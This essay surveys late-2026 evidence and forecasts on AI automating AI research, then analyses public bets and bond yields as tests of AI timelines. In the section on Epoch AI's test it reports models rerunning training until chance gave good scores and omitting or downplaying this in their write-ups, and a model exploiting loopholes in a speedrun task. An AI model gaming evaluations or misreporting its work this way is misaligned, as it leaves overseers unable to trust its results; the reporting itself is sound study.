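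It is encouraging that the figures of ten and twelve are close, but self-reports have a poor record, as METR's trials with programmers showed. If the reports are right, they also fit the AI Futures Project's model. Staff had reported a factor of 4 in April. A rise from 4 to 12 in about six and a half months means that the gain (the factor minus one) doubled every three and a half months, the rate that earlier surveys had suggested. At that rate, the factor of 20 that Kokotajlo associated with an Automated Coder would arrive early in 2027. However, the survey questions may have differed somewhat each time, and Kokotajlo's factor is for programming alone.

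None of this measures *r*, because Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period, and adding cheap labour would speed up progress for a while whether *r* was 2 or 0.5. The two cases would diverge later. Cotra explains that if returns are poor, the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, because each new improvement takes more work. She thinks the uplift will keep growing, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Robert Wilbin, she had earlier expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s.

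### The test that models failed

Epoch AI tested directly whether AI could do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method for the later stages of training and asked them to invent a better one, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Epoch judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

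On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal running times it achieved 15% of the gain. Sol seems to have managed even this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

Both models then hid the problem by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such agents would have to check every result by hand, which would offset some of the time they save.

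The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly reimplementing the technique without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. The models evidently had trouble implementing a known idea as well as coming up with one.

The test may be harsher than it looks. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, so the models had to match one of the successes among many human attempts. Nobody knows how often a human team would find something equally good with 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint. The result also covers only one method and comes from the first run of a test that Epoch AI plans to repeat.

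Models do better where experiments need little compute and the score is clear. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Each entry's score comes from 200 runs, enough to average out the luck that the models exploited in Epoch AI's test. Older models had mostly trimmed the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas, and was also good at exploiting loopholes in the task.

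AI agents are still weak at open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes this to a lack of creativity and judgment, and says that compute limits or the need for real-world data might slow progress even if agents acquired both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work, though the two models in the title lead Epoch's capabilities index.

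These failures are compatible with METR's result, because an AI that cannot finish a project alone can still make a good researcher much faster. METR measured the progress human researchers made with AI help on tasks with clear answers, while Epoch AI measured what AI did alone.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible.

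AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. He thinks the models succeeded by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, on problems whose answers could be checked.

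He then argues that this ability is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a long list of settled conjectures may add little to that. Toby Ord had objected that AI showed almost no sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. In Patel's view, AI companies don't need AI to do either, because they want a recipe that trains a better model and don't much care why it works.

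Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, gives the transformer as a historical example. He believes people could have invented it two years earlier than they did in 2017, because others had already found attention, the mechanism at its centre. If he is right, the field's most valuable idea could have come sooner from someone persistent enough to combine known parts.

Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure, since models learn to game a bad measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. He also answered the objection that data matters more than algorithms. A study he had commissioned compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained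 more of the progress. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so he argued that AI could do it too.

The analogy with mathematics breaks down on compute, because testing a training method takes far more of it than checking a proof. The results are also noisy enough for a model to misread them or mislead its graders. The mathematics example therefore supports Patel's claim that AI can supply research labour, but it is weak evidence on whether labour is what AI companies lack.

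He also cites figures on how much AI the companies use. The top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are evidence of rapid adoption, but neither company measured the value of the work.

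### The forecasts of November 2026

| Forecaster | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion gives AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion gives AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow | About 1 in 3 |
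| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10% to 20% over three years, so 20% is the top of his range. The gap between him and Kokotajlo is smaller than it sounds. With Kokotajlo at 50% and Erdil at 20%, Kokotajlo's forecast would score 1.3 bits better if the explosion comes, and Erdil's would score about 0.7 bits better if it doesn't. Patel had planned on a debate and wrote that the two agreed on far more than he had expected.

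Erdil's two forecasts are consistent only if he expects the yearly chance of an explosion to fall. He gives an explosion a 20% chance by 2029, or roughly 10 points a year. If full automation is close enough to the same event, reaching 50% by 2040 adds fewer than 3 points a year after that. The yearly chance fell similarly in Cotra's 2022 forecast, because she expected spending on compute to slow down.

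Kokotajlo's forecast depends mostly on companies fully automating AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and that the automated researchers would soon fix AI's remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty learning from little data.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. Patel (2026) records his new estimate, for a single year, in *Paul Christiano*. If the chance stayed the same in each later year, the cumulative chance would reach almost 60% by the end of 2028, close to Kokotajlo's figure. Christiano did not make that calculation, and someone who expects an explosion either soon or not at all would get a lower figure.

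Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as most worried, in the short term, about automation rapidly raising the quality and quantity of labour in AI research. Christiano also wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He would have less reason to single out algorithms if he thought chips were the main limit.

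### Chips are still growing, more slowly

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates from sales data that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. At the present rate, the computing power sold each quarter would take two and a half years to grow tenfold, compared with 15 months at the 2023 rate.

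This gives anyone who bases AI timelines on compute a reason to expect later dates, and Erdil had predicted in 2025 that compute growth would have to slow. But the direct effect is modest. If growth in training compute slowed from 3.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.16 fewer orders of magnitude a year, while the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic adds about 0.9.

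The slowdown matters much more if experiments are the bottleneck, because the supply of chips then also determines the speed of algorithmic progress. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold, a difference due mostly to newer chips being better suited to agents. Even without better algorithms, a company could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of raw compute as a year before. The automated workforce is growing faster than the compute for its experiments, and extra researchers help least under those conditions.

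Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so companies give up sales when they assign chips to research. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. The chip shortage may help explain this, because a company short of chips can have better models and still be unable to sell much more.

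### How much of the dispute is about compute and algorithms

By Erdil's account, most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the roles of computing power and algorithms in automated AI research. In 2021, by contrast, differences in what people chose to forecast explained as much of the disagreement over timelines as their views on compute did. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave probabilities for the same event by the same date. Erdil identified a long-running software loop as the mechanism they disagree on, and he thinks the evidence for it is too weak to justify a high probability.

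The old camps have partly swapped arguments. People who expected AGI soon used to point to growing compute. Those who now expect it soonest rely on algorithms improving without that growth, while sceptics argue that automated researchers will run short of compute.

The older objection that present methods lack a necessary idea also survives in part. In September, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical reason could explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten could imagine that today's approach, a transformer improved by reinforcement learning, has a ceiling well below the best possible learner, so that automated researchers might perfect it and get stuck. Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that AI might master every benchmark people create without the skill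 carrying over to real situations, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected new models to keep amazing people for a month before their weaknesses hold up the work again.

Both sides mostly agree on what AI has done so far. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated in the future but does not claim that it already is, and Owen and Bye, who reported the models' failure, also called recent progress exceptionally fast. The two sides disagree about the value of *r* and how far labour can replace chips, and the public evidence on both is poor. A company could test this cleanly by holding its chips constant while its automated workforce grew, but with demand as it is, none has a reason to try.

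Erdil's views have changed a lot since 2025, when he said that success at unfamiliar Pokémon games would greatly change his mind. He now expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

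## Wagers still open and what they could settle

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X against very fast economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and three more people had joined by 16 August. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out three separate bets, all at 4 to 1.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
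|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The totals are $60,000 and $240,000, so the implied probability of fast growth is 20%.

### Fifteen per cent in a year

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a recovery from a recession can't win the bet by itself. If GDP per person fell by 15% and then recovered fully within a year, it would have grown 17.6% from the bottom but would be no higher than before the recession.

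Another clause counts only humans as people. Without it, if statisticians included AI systems in the population, an economy with as many AI systems as humans would look half as rich per head, and MacAskill's side could lose during an enormous boom. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, but the parties will wait for a later estimate if the first falls between 14.5% and 15.5%.

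According to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, GDP per person grew by about 2% a year over the twentieth century, so 15% is roughly seven years of ordinary growth in one. Growth that fast would answer most of the sceptics' objections, but AI might become extremely capable without producing it. One participant in the debate gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and the other gave 10% to 20%. If both thought there was an even chance of such AI arriving early enough to affect the bet, the first would put fast growth at about 33% and the second at 5% to 10%. They would take opposite sides at these odds even though they agreed about AI timelines.

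The two kinds of forecast can be far apart, as in Ren and Khoja's *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025). They gave a 65% chance that AI would be able to do a remote employee's job by the end of 2027, and a 75% chance that world output would double within a four-year period by 2040, which takes growth of about 19% a year. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the wager a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

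Older growth bets allow more time. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes Matthew Barnett's wagers with Ted Sanders and Bryan Caplan, which Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises to 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if AI changes the economy dramatically, for better or worse, and Caplan judges whether the conditions have plausibly been met. The longer deadlines allow for slow adoption, but the results may come too late to inform decisions about AI.

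### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier and expected rapid progress in AI, agreed on the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Each has promised to donate his own sum even if he wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity.

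Brundage breaks even at 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If the tasks are independent, he needs about an 89% chance on each to be that confident of completing at least eight, and two of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays. Marcus only had to think that Brundage's chance was below 91%, so readers can infer almost nothing about his beliefs from the odds. Both men warned readers about this. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

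A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has done it. The ten tasks cannot require ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Likely to count now? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers | No well-known test of the whole task | Perhaps |
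| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Metaculus forecasters gave 99% before 2030 | Probably |
| Write short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts | Models write fluently but still invent things | Perhaps |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | AI finishes some games but learns slowly | Not yet |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Ren and Khoja gave 85% by the end of 2027 | Perhaps |
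| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI writes most of the code at some AI companies | Depends on "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | AI still explains its own research poorly | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known example | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis | Disputed |
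| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Very long machine-checked proofs | Probably |

The video-game task is the most likely to change before the deadline. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. Even Fable's 50-hour run in June was slow for a task that allows minutes or hours. In July Bogaart and colleagues reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on a new benchmark based on a complex board game. But GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, and even Ege Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

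Three of the tasks forbid made-up claims, which models still produce. *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI* (Marcus, 2026) cites a journalist's report that the US military scrambled to intercept a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on board. Such a failure is serious, but it is weak evidence about the bet, because a developer with $1 million could build a system that checks every claim against its source. The judges will have more trouble with the word "bug-free", because read literally it sets a standard that professional programmers rarely meet in 10,000 lines of code.

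Marcus and Brundage softened the mathematics task after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI must now succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the proofs may rely only on results in or close to existing formal libraries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than anything the test would include, but success on one theorem does not guarantee success on all 20 papers. It is harder to say whether that proof also counts as a discovery, because the judges would have to weigh the human contribution and decide whether settling an old conjecture shifts a paradigm.

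If AI fails at the two literary tasks, Brundage needs all eight of the others to win. Suppose the film, novel, biography, legal, coding and proof tasks each have a 90% chance of counting by the deadline, the games 75%, the discoveries 50%, and each literary task 20%. If the outcomes are independent, Brundage has about a 35% chance of winning, which is twice what forecasters gave him in early 2025 but far below 91%.

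*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. A generous panel might now accept six. Both men agree that solving eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but solving only seven would be weak evidence against it, since hardly any human could write a prize-winning novel and also make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A reader of the terms told Marcus that this probably made the bet a good deal for him.

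### The crash that came too late

Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is a trader, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt staked $5,000 to win $25,000, an implied probability of 16.7%. A crash meant that at least two of three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue in 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue in 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
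- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and the trader put it at about 4%, so both expected to profit. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which gives him an expected loss of $1,250.

By early 2026, the bettor who had predicted a crash could no longer win. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that OpenAI had earned at least $3.3 billion in January and February alone, after $13.1 billion in 2025, and that Anthropic had also easily passed its thresholds. Nvidia's figure could not decide the bet by itself. The trader on the other side agreed with the commenter and asked for payment.

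Once the companies had passed the revenue thresholds, the trader did not have to wait for the deadline, because a company's total revenue for the year can only grow.

The bet was also a poor test of Remmelt's view. He expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought subscription revenue might largely survive it, but the criteria measured revenue over a much shorter period. The two men also didn't disagree much about timelines, since both expected AI to develop more gradually than short-timeline forecasters do.

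### Why so few people bet

In the week before 3 June 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against him. For Musk to win, AI would have to do three of five things: understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long bug-free programs, and turn written proofs into checkable ones. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, report that others raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

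Musk might have won the bet Marcus offered him. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's five proposed achievements would happen before 2030. Four of the five are also in Marcus's bet with Brundage, which leaves out physical tasks such as cooking. But $500,000 means little to someone as rich as Musk, and a public loss would have embarrassed him. People who make bold claims about AI get attention whether or not they bet, so it's hard to infer much about Musk's confidence from his silence.

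Sceptics also make offers that few people accept. The forum member who reposted Jones in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

Someone who believes in short timelines has good reasons to refuse a bet, mainly that money may be worth less to them if they win. Suppose Albanie expects to be twice as rich in a world where the economy has grown by 15% in a year. An extra dollar might then matter about half as much, so his $100,000 prize would be worth about $50,000 to him. He should accept only if he thinks fast growth has at least a 33% chance, even though the odds imply 20%. Ho's loss would hurt him less for the same reason, so he could sensibly accept even if he thought the chance was as high as 33%. The odds may therefore understate the probability at which both sides would be willing to bet.

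Payment is also years away, so setting stakes aside is costly. The growth bettors set nothing aside and linked the payments to consumer prices, but they must trust one another until 2034, with only their reputations guaranteeing $300,000 in stakes. The risk of nonpayment is a fairly small problem. If Albanie thought there was a one in ten chance that Ho would not pay, his break-even probability would rise only from 20% to about 22%.

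### Paying the pessimist first

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so Bryan Caplan, the optimist, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, however bad their situation.

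Doubling the money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation (2<sup>1/13</sup> − 1). Caplan saw the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending for any reason, because he couldn't collect if it did. For him the wager is a loan, so his willingness to make it shows little about how likely he thinks extinction is.

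Yudkowsky's side is more informative, but only on some assumptions. If he discounts future money by 2% a year, $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 to him in 2017. Accepting $100 is then a good deal only if he thinks there is at least a 35% chance that he will never have to repay. But if a bank would lend to him at less than 5.5% interest, he should borrow from the bank instead, whatever he thinks about AI, because he would not have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. The amount was too small for either calculation to matter much. The terms also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky did not want the world destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

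Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports finding a second taker after nine years. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Caplan would then earn at least 19% a year, and on the same 2% assumption Colbourn would need to think extinction about 46% likely to break even. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* reports that Colbourn had already accepted €10,000 in advance on a bet that runs to the end of 2027. In it, Colbourn estimates that AGI is at most five years away and has a 90% chance of causing doom, while his opponent puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

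Caplan thinks that people who take doom seriously should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who was. The criticism is fair only for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% still expects a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and lenders want evidence of future income. A few years of extra spending may also matter little to people who would rather spend the time trying to prevent the disaster.

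If a pessimist wins a bet on human extinction, nobody is left to pay, so the optimist pays up front. This moves the default risk to the optimist, who has to find the pessimist years later and hope they can still pay.

### Interest rates as everybody's bet

The market for long-term bonds may contain a much larger bet on AI timelines. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates whether it went well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

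The usual formula for the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, *θ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and *δ* is the yearly risk that everybody dies. If impatience is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and the risk is zero, the real rate is 3%. With 30% growth, it would be 31%.

A bond's price averages over possible futures. If there is a probability *p* that AI makes the repayment worthless to its owner, the bond is worth 1 − *p* times its normal price. Over *T* years, this adds about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the annual yield.

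| Chance that repayment is worthless | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports the yield for 2 December. If 2% is normal and the excess comes entirely from fear that an intelligence explosion will make money worthless, the implied chance of that happening within ten years is about 9%. If most investors shared Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and thought money would then be worthless, the ten-year yield would be near 9%.

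In January 2023 Chow and two colleagues concluded that markets decisively rejected timelines under ten years. Yields have risen a lot since then, but one of those colleagues, Basil Halperin, still held much the same view in March 2026. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he noted that the 30-year real rate, 2.75%, was the highest in at least 20 years but within its historical range. He thought this ruled out only extreme growth arriving soon. Growth of 5% a year would be astounding, he said, but hard to detect in interest rates.

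One difficulty is that yields rise for many reasons. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation explains little of it. But *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that investors blamed heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies. The technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. AI may therefore be pushing up interest rates because companies are building data centres, even if few investors expect explosive growth. The economist John Cochrane, in the Hoover Institution's *What Surging Interest Rates Are Telling Us*, adds that rates may simply be returning to normal after two unusual decades.

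A more damaging objection is that good news about AI seems to lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

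On the simplest model, the average release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or made them think an extreme outcome slightly less likely. Other explanations fit just as well. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or may strengthen government finances and make government bonds safer. In either case, yields could fall even as investors expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data cannot show which explanation is right. If even the direction of the effect is uncertain, a 9% chance inferred from one yield is very unreliable.

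Theory doesn't settle how expectations of transformative AI should affect interest rates either. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people who are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour, and finds that competition for wealth would raise interest rates substantially beforehand. On that view, today's yields are even stronger evidence against short timelines. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brought life-extending treatments, for example, people might want to save more to afford them.

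Investors who believe in short timelines face the same obstacles as anyone betting on extinction. They can sell long-term bonds and profit if real rates rise, but rates rise only when other investors come to agree with them. If that happens just before the world changes, they will have tied up their money for years and have almost no time to enjoy the profit. A minority that is right might therefore never move bond prices. Supporters of the argument from bond yields can reply that opinion would probably shift gradually as evidence arrived, which would let early believers collect in time. Bond yields are good evidence that the investors who hold most of the world's money do not expect an imminent transformation, but much weaker evidence that the few who do expect one are wrong.

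### Tasks or effects?

The Marcus and Brundage bet will settle soon, and most people would accept a clear result as fair. But both sides in the timelines dispute expect AI to keep learning new tasks, so the bet separates them less well than the growth bet, which will take much longer to settle. The table assigns each camp plausible probabilities and shows how many bits of credit the winner would earn.

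| Wager | Short timelines | Long timelines | Credit to short timelines if it happens | Credit to long timelines if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 15% growth by the end of 2033 | 40% | 5% | 3.0 | 0.7 |

If growth reaches 15%, the people who expected it will deserve a great deal of credit. If it doesn't, their opponents will earn little more credit in 2034 than they would from the ten tasks in 2028, and they could win because of slow adoption, regulation or a shortage of chips.

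Erdil and Kokotajlo would learn little from a bet on video games, since both expect AI to master them by the end of 2027. The growth bet would separate them much better, because Kokotajlo, according to Patel, expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects full automation much later. But it would not cleanly separate Kokotajlo from Moll, who could accept all of Kokotajlo's claims about software and still doubt that factories, hospitals and building sites would change so fast.

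A bet about a demanding real-world job would probably work best. Ren and Khoja give a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be running a successful business with at least ten human employees and revenue above $10 million a year, in an industry that depends on long-term relationships with partners. To do this, an AI would have to show, for months, the agency that Erdil thought would be hardest to acquire. The result would also arrive five years before the growth bet's deadline and would not depend on the rest of the economy.

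None of these wagers would settle whether progress came from more computing power or from new ideas, just as the Olympiad gold did not, because an AI that ran a business in 2028 would have been built with more of both than the models of 2026.
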